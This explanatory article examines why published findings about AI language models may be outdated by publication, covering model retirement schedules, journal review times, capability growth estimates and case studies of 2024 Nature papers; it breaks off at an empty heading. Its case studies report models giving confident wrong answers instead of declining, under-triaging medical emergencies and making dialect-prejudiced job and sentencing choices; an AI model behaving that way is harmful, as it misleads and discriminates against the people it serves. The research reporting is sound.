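# Why findings about AI models can be out of date by the time journals publish them

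## What does it mean for a finding about an AI model to be out of date?

Scientific journals often take many months to review a paper, and AI companies replace their models every few months. By the time a paper appears, the developer may have released a successor to the model it describes, and sometimes has switched that model off. Axios covered the problem in February 2026 in *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. Its main example was an Oxford University study, which found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they asked their questions. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose pointed out that the participants had used only three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

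The models were old, but we can't tell from their release dates alone whether people still get wrong health advice from chatbots.

### How models come and go

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. New weights make a new model, even if the name stays the same. Developers often give a fixed version, called a snapshot, a dated name such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". A product name like "ChatGPT" doesn't identify one version, because OpenAI can change the model behind it at any time. One name can even cover two models on the same day. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that it could route requests for its Claude Fable 5 model to the older Opus 4.8 if they set off a safeguard. If a paper gives only the name "ChatGPT" and the month of testing, readers can't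 be sure which model was tested.

Most researchers never have a copy of the model's weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's computers through an API, an interface for other software, and depend on the developer to keep the model running. Models with public weights, such as Llama 3, are the exception, since anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy.

A model is superseded once its developer releases a successor. The developer usually keeps the old model available for a while and then retires it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models but says it may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It has set 11 December 2026 as the last day for GPT-5, sixteen months after the date in the snapshot's name. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on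 5 August 2026, exactly a year after its snapshot date, and it rules out retiring its newest models only for the first year after release. A team that tested one of those newest models on launch day and then spent a year in review could find the model gone when the paper came out.

Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access as a downside of retiring models. It has promised to preserve the weights of its old models and hopes to make those models publicly available again some day. It formally retired Claude Opus 3 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to researchers and others who apply for API access. The company has not committed to doing the same for every model.

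Scientists keep using models well after release. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models across more than 108,000 papers citing them, counting only papers that used the model as part of their method. Use of the typical model rose, peaked and fell. The peak came four years after release for models from 2019, but a year and a half after release for those from 2023. Lifespan, defined as the time a model's use stays above half its peak, was 23% shorter with each later release year. Some of that shortening may come from the method. The data stop at the end of 2025 and exclude models whose use was still rising, so a 2023 model could be included only if it had peaked early. Trišović reports that the trend remains when she requires a minimum model age. Papers were also counted by publication year, so the measured time from release to peak includes publication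 delay.

### Journals, preprints and peer review

Authors submit a manuscript to a journal's editors. An editor may reject it at once or send it out for peer review, in which referees, usually two or three researchers in the same field, judge whether the methods support the conclusions. The referees commonly ask for changes. The authors revise the manuscript, the referees may review it again, and the editor decides whether to accept it. After acceptance, the journal's staff edit and typeset the paper and put it online. "Review time" here means the time from submission to acceptance, including the weeks or months the authors spend revising.

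A preprint is a paper that its authors post on a public server themselves, before peer review or without it. It can be online within days, but no referee has checked it. Posting a paper quickly doesn't shorten the earlier delays, though. Iacono found three preprints, all posted on the same day in July 2026, whose newest models were already between 455 and 722 days old.

### An old model, a test nobody can rerun, a conclusion that fails

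People who call a finding out of date may mean that the model is old, that nobody can repeat the test, or that the conclusion does not hold for the models in use now. A finding can be out of date in the first two senses and still be true of current models.

A finding's age alone is a poor guide to whether it is out of date. Iacono records a model as superseded if a public successor in the same family exists, even if the successor is no better at the task studied. In his view, a 500-day-old study can still be the best source on the system it tested, while a 20-day-old benchmark result can mislead if the product tested switches between models without notifying the user.

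When a developer retires a model, outsiders can no longer check whether earlier findings about it are accurate, though they may be. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured again (METR, 2026), but it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were too far behind the frontier (the most capable models publicly available at the time) to be worth the work, some needed too much special software, and some were no longer available to the public. Among the models METR did remeasure, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, mostly because of the new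 tasks and chance variation between runs.

The health-advice study is easier to repeat for now, because anyone can still run Llama 3 and OpenAI will serve its last listed GPT-4o snapshots until 14 January 2027.

Whether a conclusion still holds depends a good deal on how its authors worded it. Iacono compares two sentences based on the same data. One reports that GPT-4o scored 68% when researchers queried it in September 2024. This describes a past event, so no later release can make it false. The other says that large language models achieve 68%. This is a class-level claim, a statement about language models in general that rests on tests of particular ones, and each new model could prove it wrong. Iacono uses the term "claim currency" for the extent to which a conclusion still has proper support after the models and the tools around them have changed.

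The Oxford result remains true of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. A headline saying that AI gives bad health advice needs evidence about current models. So does the reply that GPT-5.2 has fixed the problem, though critics of old studies tend to forget this. The problem came mostly from how people asked, and a more capable model might or might not draw out the details they omitted. Experiments are needed to show how often conclusions still hold when the model changes.

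### Adding up the delay

The age of a model at publication, counted from the release of the newest model in the study, is a simple sum:

**model age at publication = age of the model when tested + testing to submission + submission to acceptance + acceptance to publication**

If testing takes weeks or months, the first term extends to the last day of testing. The figures below are invented to show how the parts combine.

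| Stage (invented example) | Months | Who has the work in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Model's release to end of testing | 3 | Authors |
| End of testing to submission | 4 | Authors |
| Submission to acceptance | 9 | Journal and referees for 6, authors revising for 3 |
| Acceptance to publication | 1 | Journal |
| **Model age at publication** | **17** | |

Ten of the seventeen months, nearly 60%, fall between submission and publication. The journal's editors, referees and production staff account for seven of those ten months, about 41% of the total, and the authors held the manuscript for the other three. If the journal's work had taken no time, the model would still have been ten months old at publication. If the authors had posted a preprint on the day they submitted, readers would have had the result when the model was seven months old.

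These stages are harder to separate in real papers. If one journal rejects a paper and another publishes it, the second journal normally prints only the date it received the manuscript itself. The months at the first journal are then counted as part of "testing to submission" and make the authors look slow. The sum counts from the newest model, so a team that adds one recent model during revision makes its paper look more current, even if nearly all the results come from older models. Fast publication after acceptance also doesn't make up for earlier delays. One paper in Iacono's collection appeared three days after acceptance, but its newest model was about 287 days old.

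### Three distances between a tested model and the present

Iacono calls model age, counted in days, calendar distance, and describes two other measures. Generational distance is the number and scale of the releases that have followed the tested model. System distance covers changes in whether the model can search the web or use other tools, how much it reasons before answering, and what instructions the developer gives it.

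A finding's age in days can differ greatly from its age in releases. Anthropic lists a snapshot date of 1 October 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1 November 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5. By early December 2026, it had released one successor to Haiku 4.5 and five to Opus 4.5 (4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5). If two studies had tested these models in the same week, their findings would be almost the same age in days, but the Haiku findings would be one release behind and the Opus findings five. OpenAI released models at a similar pace this autumn. According to endoflife.date, a community site that tracks software releases, GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks later. Counting releases is also an imperfect measure, because developers choose the version numbers and a new version may bring a large change or hardly any.

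System distance is the hardest to see from outside. METR measured a little of it in January 2026, when it also changed the software that runs its tests. With the same tasks and models, its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes under the old software to 6.0 under the new, while its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. The error margins are wide and overlap. Of the five models compared, only GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 had scores on individual tasks that differed by more than chance would explain. The effect was modest, but only the test software changed, and giving a model a search engine is a much bigger intervention.

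Sometimes the settings used in an older study are no longer available. Researchers often fix a model's "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is, to make their results easier to repeat. Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and even under earlier versions its newer models reject any value but the default. Anyone repeating an older study on a current Claude model may therefore have to change the settings as well as the model.

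The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the tested model and the frontier model on a stated date. None of the three distances measures this gap, so estimating it requires a test that both models have taken.

### How much can change during a year of review

METR's time horizon is one such test. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the horizon doubles about 3.3 times during a twelve-month review, and the best public models at the end can complete software tasks about ten times as long as the best ones could at the start. Over the seventeen months of the invented example, the factor is about 26.

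How much changes during a review depends heavily on the doubling time. In its January update, METR put this at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days for the period since 2023. Those figures imply growth of about 3.3 times and 7 times a year, so "tenfold" describes the recent pace and would overstate the change during most reviews of a few years ago. The doubling time seems more robust than the time horizons used to calculate it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the web forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the yearly factor between about 8 and 13.

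It is less clear how much improvement a tenfold increase represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

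The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and worse performance on messier work. Talking with a worried person who leaves out half their symptoms is very messy work. The tenfold figure is a good reason to suspect that a result about what models cannot do has changed during review, but it measures the length of software tasks and does not show that any particular finding has changed.

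## How long does journal review take, and where does the time go?

The tenfold figure assumed that review takes twelve months, but the median time from submission to acceptance in 2025 was 321 days at Nature and 184 days at Science. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of software tasks that AI can handle would grow seven- or eightfold during the median review at Nature and about threefold at Science.

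Both journals publish these medians, and Manusights' guides *Nature Review Time* and *Science Journal Review Time* reproduce them. Manusights sells manuscript checks to authors, and its own estimates deserve more caution than the numbers it copies. One guide puts the wait for a decision from Nature's referees at three to six months, while the other puts it at about two months.

### From submission to publication

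An editor reads each paper first. Nature's own staff decide which papers go to referees, and they usually tell authors within a week if their paper won't be sent. At Science, the staff editor normally consults the Board of Reviewing Editors, a group of outside scientists who advise on whether a paper deserves full review. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, gives the first decision to an academy member on its editorial board, according to Manusights' *PNAS Review Time*. This stage is short and entirely under the journal's control, and most papers get no further. PNAS declines more than half of its submissions here, and Science sent only 15% of its own to referees in 2025.

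The editor of a surviving paper then has to find referees, who are usually unpaid and have their own research to do. Nature asks referees to report within about two weeks of agreeing, but an editor may need to send several invitations to get two or three acceptances. The radiologist Michael Bruno, writing on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen in March 2026, says that every editor he knows complains about this and that many invitations go unanswered. The workload is also growing. Science and its sister journal Science Advances received an average of about 22,000 manuscripts a year over five years in the late 2010s. In 2025 they received more than 50,000, according to the University of Vermont.

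Science's figures allow a rough estimate of how long the search for referees takes. Its median time from submission to a first decision after outside review was 64 days in 2025. Screening should take no more than two weeks of that, because Science says it tells authors within about that time if it won't review their paper. Referees usually get another two weeks. The remaining five weeks or so must go to finding referees, waiting for late ones and deciding what to do when they disagree.

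The authors then revise the paper, and this stage can take months. At Science, about 120 of the 184 days to acceptance come after the typical first decision from referees. At Nature, authors report waiting about two months for that decision, which leaves more than eight of the ten and a half months to acceptance. These estimates are rough because the first-decision figures include papers rejected after review, while the acceptance figures don't. Still, the first round of review seems to take up less than half of the delay at both journals, and well under half at Nature.

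It is harder to tell how much of the remaining time authors spend with the manuscript. Manusights calls revision the largest part of Nature's 321 days. SciRev, a website where authors report their experiences with journals, offers some support for this. Its 90 reports on Nature give an average "total handling" time of four months for accepted papers, while Nature's own figures give a median of ten and a half. If the handling time excludes the months when authors had the manuscript, then authors hold it for more than half of the review time. But 90 volunteers are a small and perhaps unusual sample. It also seems a bit unfair to blame authors for all those months, since the editor decides how much work they have to do.

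A revised paper often goes back to the same referees, who may ask for more changes. Nature's authors report an average of 1.6 rounds of review. *Which Review Aspect Has a Greater Impact* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the tone of referees' reports published by Nature Communications from 2016 to 2020 with the time from submission to acceptance. Papers with harsher reports tended to take longer, but the relationship was weak. The paper also summarises a study of 778,345 papers by Liang and colleagues, which found that more novel articles tend to take longer. The first study of a new kind of AI system may therefore face a longer review.

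*Publishing Without Journals* (2026), a proposal to replace journals with an open archive, describes much of the interval before certification as "pure overhead". The causes it lists include the search for referees, postponed reports, revision rounds that run one after another and a queue for production. The description fits the first two months fairly well, but it fits the revision months less well because some of that time goes into doing science.

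After acceptance, the journal has the paper to itself again. Editing, typesetting and scheduling took a median of 62 days at Science in 2025, which is surprisingly long for a stage at which the scientific judgement is already complete. It adds a third to the time before acceptance. PNAS reported an average of 27 days in an archived PNAS FAQ from 2020. Royal Society's *Publishing times* lists 2025 medians of between 32 and 70 days for the six of its journals shown here:

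| Royal Society journal | Final decision to online publication | Submission to online publication |
|---|---|---|
| Proceedings B | 32 days | 217 days |
| Open Biology | 35 days | 155 days |
| Biology Letters | 39 days | 140 days |
| Royal Society Open Science | 40 days | 184 days |
| Interface | 54 days | 183 days |
| Proceedings A | 70 days | 258 days |

### What the official figures count

Nature, five of its sister journals, Science and PNAS give these figures for 2025:

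| Journal | Submission to first decision | Submission to first decision after review | Submission to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 8 days | – | 321 days |
| Nature Methods | 10 days | – | 276 days |
| Nature Cell Biology | 8 days | – | 260 days |
| Nature Communications | 9 days | – | 242 days |
| Communications Biology | 6 days | – | 217 days |
| Nature Metabolism | 7 days | – | 204 days |
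| Science | 8 days | 64 days | 184 days |
| PNAS | 10 days | 45 days | – |

The last published interval for PNAS, which runs to online publication instead, is 6.5 months. The 2020 FAQ gave 5.5 months, so PNAS seems to have become slower.

The first column is nearly useless to anyone whose paper will eventually appear, because it includes every submission and counts an editor's rejection as a first decision. A decision to send the paper out for review also counts, at least at Nature. *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 68,047 submissions to Science from 2015 to 2020. Editors rejected 28.1% of them outright and sent 69.5% to the Board of Reviewing Editors, then declined three-quarters of that group. Only 17.4% of all submissions reached referees, and Science accepted 6.1%. Because more than four in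 five submissions stopped at screening, the median first decision is bound to be a screening decision.

The share of papers that editors decide without peer review varies between journals. The Royal Society's first-decision times, which run from 12 to 33 days, include both papers that editors decided alone and papers that went to referees. Research presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference about scientific publishing, found that journals often didn't make clear whether their time to first decision included peer review. It also found that highly selective journals reached a first decision in a median of 3 days, compared with 13 for less selective ones. Selective journals reject many papers without review, so the shorter median doesn't show that their referees work faster.

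The acceptance column has the opposite bias. It covers only accepted papers, and it includes all the time their authors spent revising. A normal revision doesn't restart the count at Nature. But some journals reject a paper, invite the authors to rework it and then treat the new version as a fresh submission. The printed dates then leave out the months before the rejection, just as they do when authors move to a different journal. Science's figures also cover only research papers, not review articles, according to Manusights' *Publishing in Science*.

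The website Journal Metrics provides a check on publishers' summaries by calculating review times from the dates printed with individual papers. For 100 Nature Communications articles from 2024 and 2025, the median time from submission to acceptance was 248 days, close to the journal's official figure of 242. The middle half of the articles took between 177 and 338 days.

### Does it take a year or more?

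Review takes less than a year for most papers at most of these journals, though people often say it takes "a year or more". Adding Science's two medians gives about eight months from submission to online publication, and PNAS takes six and a half. At Nature Communications, fewer than a quarter of the papers in the Journal Metrics sample took a year or more to reach acceptance.

The phrase is closest to the truth at Nature. Adding even a few weeks of production to 321 days brings the typical paper to about eleven and a half months, and many must take longer than a year. The phrase may also be true of the total time a paper spends at several journals. Suppose referees reject a study at Nature after two months, other referees reject it at Science after 64 days, and Nature Communications then accepts it in its median time. That takes about 367 days, even if the authors resubmit the same day each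 time. Rejections by editors take far less time, usually a week or two each.

An article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR) gives a higher figure for the delay. In *Our AI-Powered Discoveries Are Trapped in a Predigital System*, Chew (2026) writes that the step from preprint to peer-reviewed publication often takes 12 to 18 months, and worries about what this means for digital health, where technology can become obsolete in a year. He cites a 2013 paper by Björk and Solomon, *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, which doesn't really support the claim because it measured the time to publication from submission rather than from preprint. It also sampled 2,700 papers from across the disciplines, including the arts and business, and did not single out digital health.

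Their averages ran from nine months in chemistry to eighteen in business and economics, with science, technology and medicine at the fast end. So the upper figure of 18 months seems to describe economists better than digital-health researchers. Most of the variation in time to acceptance lay between papers at the same journal, as Zhou and colleagues note in their summary, which is another reason not to treat any average as a forecast. Chew may still be right about some preprints, especially those that several journals turn down. Showing it would take the posting and publication dates of actual digital-health papers. (His own article, a commentary, reached JMIR on 24 March 2026. The journal accepted it that day and published it a week later.)

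### Conferences and rolling review

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so much of their work never goes to a journal of this kind. These conferences referee full papers and announce every decision on a date fixed in advance. NeurIPS, one of the largest, closed submissions for its 2025 meeting on 15 May and sent out decisions on 18 September, 126 days later. That is about twice as long as Science takes to reach its first decision after review, but the conference is still faster overall because its decision is normally final. Authors can answer the referees in writing during the review, but there is no four-month revision period.

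Conference deadlines also cause delays. A team that finishes its experiments the day after the deadline, or whose paper is rejected, has to wait for another conference. This wait counts as time before submission when calculating model age.

Transactions on Machine Learning Research, a journal founded in 2022, tries to match the speed of conferences without their deadlines. It accepts submissions at any time, a system known as rolling review. Referees have two weeks to report on a paper of ordinary length, then discuss it with the authors for about two weeks before recommending a decision. Those are targets, though, and actual times can be quite different. The Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, which covers a different field, aims to publish articles within one to three months of their entering review. According to HKS Misinformation Review's *About our Numbers*, its actual times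 in 2024 were 42 days to a first decision after review, 124 to acceptance and another 32 to publication. The total of about five months is much shorter than at Science or Nature, but still long enough for an AI company to replace a model.

### A study published 47 days after launch

Journals can publish much faster when they choose to. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and Nature Medicine published an independent test of it online on 23 February, according to NDTV. In those 47 days, the researchers tested the product and wrote the paper, and the journal reviewed, accepted and produced it. Manusights estimates that authors at Nature Medicine normally wait 8 to 14 weeks for a first decision after review, then spend three to six months revising.

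Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested whether ChatGPT Health would tell people to go to hospital when they needed to. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they describe presenting 60 short medical cases written by clinicians under 16 conditions each, such as with a relative playing down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It handled stroke and severe allergic reactions correctly, but told some patients with impending respiratory failure to get checked within 24 to 48 hours.

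The journal "fast-tracked" the study, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. The design probably helped as well. Written cases need no patients, so the team could run the whole test as soon as the product was available. The Oxford health-advice study had to find participants and watch them consult a chatbot. That method is slower, but it revealed the most important failure in that study, which was in how people asked their questions. Some of the triage study's speed came from asking an easier question, since cases that clinicians have already written up neatly can't reveal that failure.

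Fast publication also doesn't guarantee that the underlying model was new. The 47 days run from the product's launch, and OpenAI could have built the product on a model that was already some months old. The result could still become outdated, because the test measured the system at one moment, as the digital-health news site DHInsights points out. The team made the test easier to repeat by posting all 960 prompts and responses publicly.

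Expedited review is an old idea, mostly from medicine. The Scientist's *What about Fast-track?*, written about two decades ago, reports that The Lancet, the British Medical Journal and JMIR all guaranteed to publish successful fast-track papers within four weeks of receipt. It also reports that Science accepted Woo-Suk Hwang's 2005 paper on human cloning, which later turned out to be fraudulent, 58 days after submission, when the journal's average was 81. One fraud doesn't show that fast review is careless, and another 23 days might not have exposed it. The Scientist found no clear evidence either way on whether speed harms the quality of review. Science has since become slower, going from that average of 81 days to a median of 184.

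## Were the Nature papers of 2024 out of date when they appeared?

On 25 September 2024, Nature published a study of 32 language models, the newest of which had come out 14 months earlier. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that bigger and more heavily trained models got more answers right, but also gave wrong answers where older models had given no usable answer. Four experts commented the same day in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), and three pointed to newer models that the team hadn't tested.

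Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, wrote that Nature had received the paper in June 2023 and taken more than a year to publish it, so the models were 2023 versions. OpenAI had since released GPT-4o and o1, and Meta had released Llama 3. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia thought the absence of o1 was perhaps the paper's biggest limitation, and called the paper another example of results going out of date before publication. Josep Curto, from the same university, also listed missing models, but added that new ones appear every week and that it is difficult to do such a study without settling on a fixed list.

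Curto has a point, since a team that added every new model would never finish. But a team can stop adding models a month before publication or two years before, and we can't tell from his argument how long a gap is too long. That depends on what the paper claims about models the team didn't test.

### Four papers and their dates

Three other papers that Nature published that summer are useful to compare because they make quite different kinds of claims. In June, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presented a method for catching one type of false answer, intended for any language model. In July, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) argued that models deteriorate when developers train them on the output of earlier models. In August, *AI generates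 covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models were prejudiced against speakers of African American English.

| Paper | Received | Accepted | Published | Newest model tested | Model age at publication | Some of the strongest public models that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | – | 12 April 2024 | 19 June 2024 | Mistral 7B Instruct (September 2023) | 9 months | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus |
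| Shumailov and colleagues | 20 October 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 24 July 2024 | OPT-125m (May 2022) | almost 27 months | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Hofmann and colleagues | – | – | 28 August 2024 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | up to 17 months | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Zhou and colleagues | June 2023 | – | 25 September 2024 | Llama 2 (July 2023) | 14 months | o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

None of the four teams tested a model released in 2024. Review explains only part of this. Shumailov's paper was accepted 207 days after submission, compared with Nature's 2025 median of 321, and was published 71 days later. The model it studied was already 17 months old when Nature received the manuscript, so the findings would have been about an old model even if Nature had published them immediately.

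The complaint about slow journals fits Zhou's paper best. It appeared between 15 and 16 months after Nature received it. Nature published the June and July papers about ten weeks after accepting them. If the gap between acceptance and publication was the same for Zhou's paper, review lasted around 13 months.

The researchers used some of that time to make the study more thorough, though its models grew older in the meantime. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, after Nature had received the manuscript, so the team must have added it during review. They almost certainly added their hardest science questions then too, because those come from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions released in November 2023.

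Some of these results were also public months before Nature published them. Shumailov's team posted a preprint of the model-collapse result in May 2023, 14 months before it appeared in the journal, and Hofmann's team posted a preprint of the dialect result in March 2024, about six months before. Three of the semantic-entropy paper's four authors had presented its basic idea at a machine-learning conference in 2023.

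### A trend that ends in 2023

Zhou's team compared ten GPT models, from the small GPT-3 ada of 2020 to two versions of GPT-4 from 2023, with ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. They gave the models five kinds of task:

- adding two numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another
- answering science questions
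- transforming information, for example by putting a list in alphabetical order

The team asked each question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They sorted these into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which covers refusals, evasions and text that doesn't answer the question.

Larger models did better, as did models trained to follow instructions or to produce answers that people preferred. But these models rarely declined to answer when they didn't know, and GPT-4 almost never did. They also made mistakes on questions that people find easy, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest questions. In a separate experiment, people checking the answers often accepted wrong ones. The team concluded that there was no range of difficulty in which users could count on a model either to be right or to decline to answer.

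The team didn't test GPT-4o, Llama 3 or o1. Haya thought it reasonable to apply the conclusions to the first two, because their developers had built them in much the same way as their predecessors. He was more doubtful about o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. He tried o1-preview by hand on example prompts from the paper and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. His distinction seems right, because one release of a new kind can weaken a conclusion about a trend more than several releases of the old kind.

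The paper listed among its limitations that it excluded models that use outside tools or "sophisticated reasoning techniques", which might show different dynamics. OpenAI released such a model, o1, on 12 September, 13 days before publication. The paper could not fairly be expected to include o1, since production alone takes longer than that. But GPT-4o had been available for more than four months, so there may have been time to add it.

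Correct and incorrect answers could not have kept rising together indefinitely. Every answer is correct, incorrect or avoidant, so the three shares add up to 100%. While a model avoids many questions, its developer can replace avoidance with a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, and both shares rise. Once avoidance is close to zero, any further gain in correct answers has to reduce the share of incorrect ones. GPT-4 was already near that point on some tasks. Much of the avoidance in the early models was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, because these models had no training in following instructions. Replacing this gibberish with plausible errors is a loss for users, who can spot gibberish easily, but this can't add more errors once the gibberish is gone.

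So the age of the models is a serious objection to the paper's title, which makes a present-tense claim about larger models in general, but a weak objection to the finding that this happened in three families of models released between 2020 and 2023. Kaltenbrunner also doubted that many people use language models for anagrams, long additions or geographical puzzles, and testing a newer model such as o1 on the same puzzles wouldn't resolve that doubt.

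### What a few dozen examples can establish

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded to the gap with an online document of examples from four models missing from the paper: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one pair, o1-preview correctly unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". In other examples, the o1 models spent between 50 and more than 140 seconds on a very hard question and then gave a wrong answer instead of saying that they couldn't solve it. The document also shows models answering a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

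Zhou's team calls these examples "anecdotal" because they are individual conversations that illustrate each problem, with no count of how often the same model succeeded. Even a model that solved 99% of the study's 1,570 anagrams would leave about 16 failures to choose from. The team used Llama with its temperature set to zero, as in the main study, but used the other three models through their public chat pages, where the developer controls the settings. The examples of models failing to decline come from the hardest 1% of questions in each set.

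A single example can still refute a universal claim, and the "mummy" example was good reason to doubt, in September 2024, that o1 had stopped making silly mistakes on easy questions. The examples also show that the paper's three problems could all occur in newer models, including models that reason before answering. But they can't show whether the problems had become rarer, and the claim that models become less reliable requires comparing how often they fail. If GPT-4 failed one easy anagram in five and o1 failed one in a hundred (invented figures), you could still fill a document like this with examples from both.

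Haya's experiment with o1-preview points the other way but has the same weakness. He reported an improvement on the paper's example prompts without giving a count. His observation is compatible with the authors' examples, since a model can be much better and still fail sometimes.

The press release was less careful than the document. In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Universitat Politècnica de València states that the researchers found the same issues in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but doesn't mention that this evidence was anecdotal. A journalist could easily have concluded that the team had rerun the whole study on the latest models.

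Researchers can rerun the tests, at least on models that are still available. The team published its questions, prompts, answers and code, and put the data in a password-protected file to keep web crawlers from collecting the questions for future training. A full run on o1 would have shown how often it failed and how often it declined to answer, which neither Haya nor the team could tell from their examples.

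### Prejudice in named models

Hofmann's team adapted a technique from the study of language and society called the matched guise, in which people listen to recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave a model a text, such as a tweet, in either African American English or Standard American English and asked about the writer. One pair of texts begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The prompt never mentions race. In the stricter version of the test, both texts have the same meaning, so a difference in the model's answers must come from the dialect.

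The team tested 12 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. They compared the adjectives the models linked to each dialect with stereotypes that American participants had expressed in a series of studies starting in 1933. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any recorded in those studies. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives in that case, but only negative ones when dialect was the only clue to race.

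The prejudice also affected decisions. Every model was less likely to match speakers of African American English with jobs, and the jobs it matched with them least often tended to require a degree. In an invented murder trial, the models chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. The team ran tests with Appalachian English and deliberately noisy text, and found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling did not explain the results.

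The table makes this paper look slightly more current than it was. GPT-4 was up to 17 months old, but GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 all date from 2019, before anything like ChatGPT existed. Some of the most striking details, such as the association with "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", come from those three. But the main effect also appeared in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it didn't depend on the older models. A finding about named models can't go out of date, and this one was important at the time because many people were still using them.

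The claim about remedies could go out of date more easily. Hofmann's team concluded that larger models and training on human feedback didn't reduce the hidden prejudice, and that human feedback widened the gap between what models expressed openly and what they associated with the dialect. Of the models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had received that training. Developers revise their training methods with each new model, so the part of the conclusion about "current practices" was bound to go out of date first.

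Later work gives mixed evidence on whether the result still holds. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same kind of probing to study the limits of training on human preferences, and all of its models expressed negative views of African Americans even when race was explicit. Hofmann's team, by contrast, found that the stereotypes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 expressed openly were all positive. That positivity may therefore have been specific to OpenAI's models more than a general effect of human feedback, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

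Researchers were still using the method in 2026, on models that didn't exist when Hofmann's paper appeared. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini, with 15 pairs of prompts in the two dialects and eight kinds of question, including some about occupation and trustworthiness. This small set takes very little time to run on a new model. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) replaced the choice of adjectives with a rating scale and had models judge each tweet alone and then next to its equivalent in the other dialect. The bias was larger when the models saw both versions. Because the way a researcher asks can change the size of the effect, a smaller number in a newer model doesn't prove that the model is fairer unless the test was the same.

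*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extended the approach to Nigerian varieties of English and to housing decisions. A language model wrote its Nigerian texts and two native speakers checked them, so the texts partly reflect how the model imitates Nigerian writing.

These studies suggest that Hofmann's question and method have lasted better than the exact results. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which draws on tests of models released up to September 2026, lists residual social biases among the effects that had weakened but not disappeared. In August 2024, the age of the models Hofmann tested was a fair reason to doubt that the prejudice was the same size in GPT-4o, but a poor reason to assume that it had gone.

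### A method meant to work on any model

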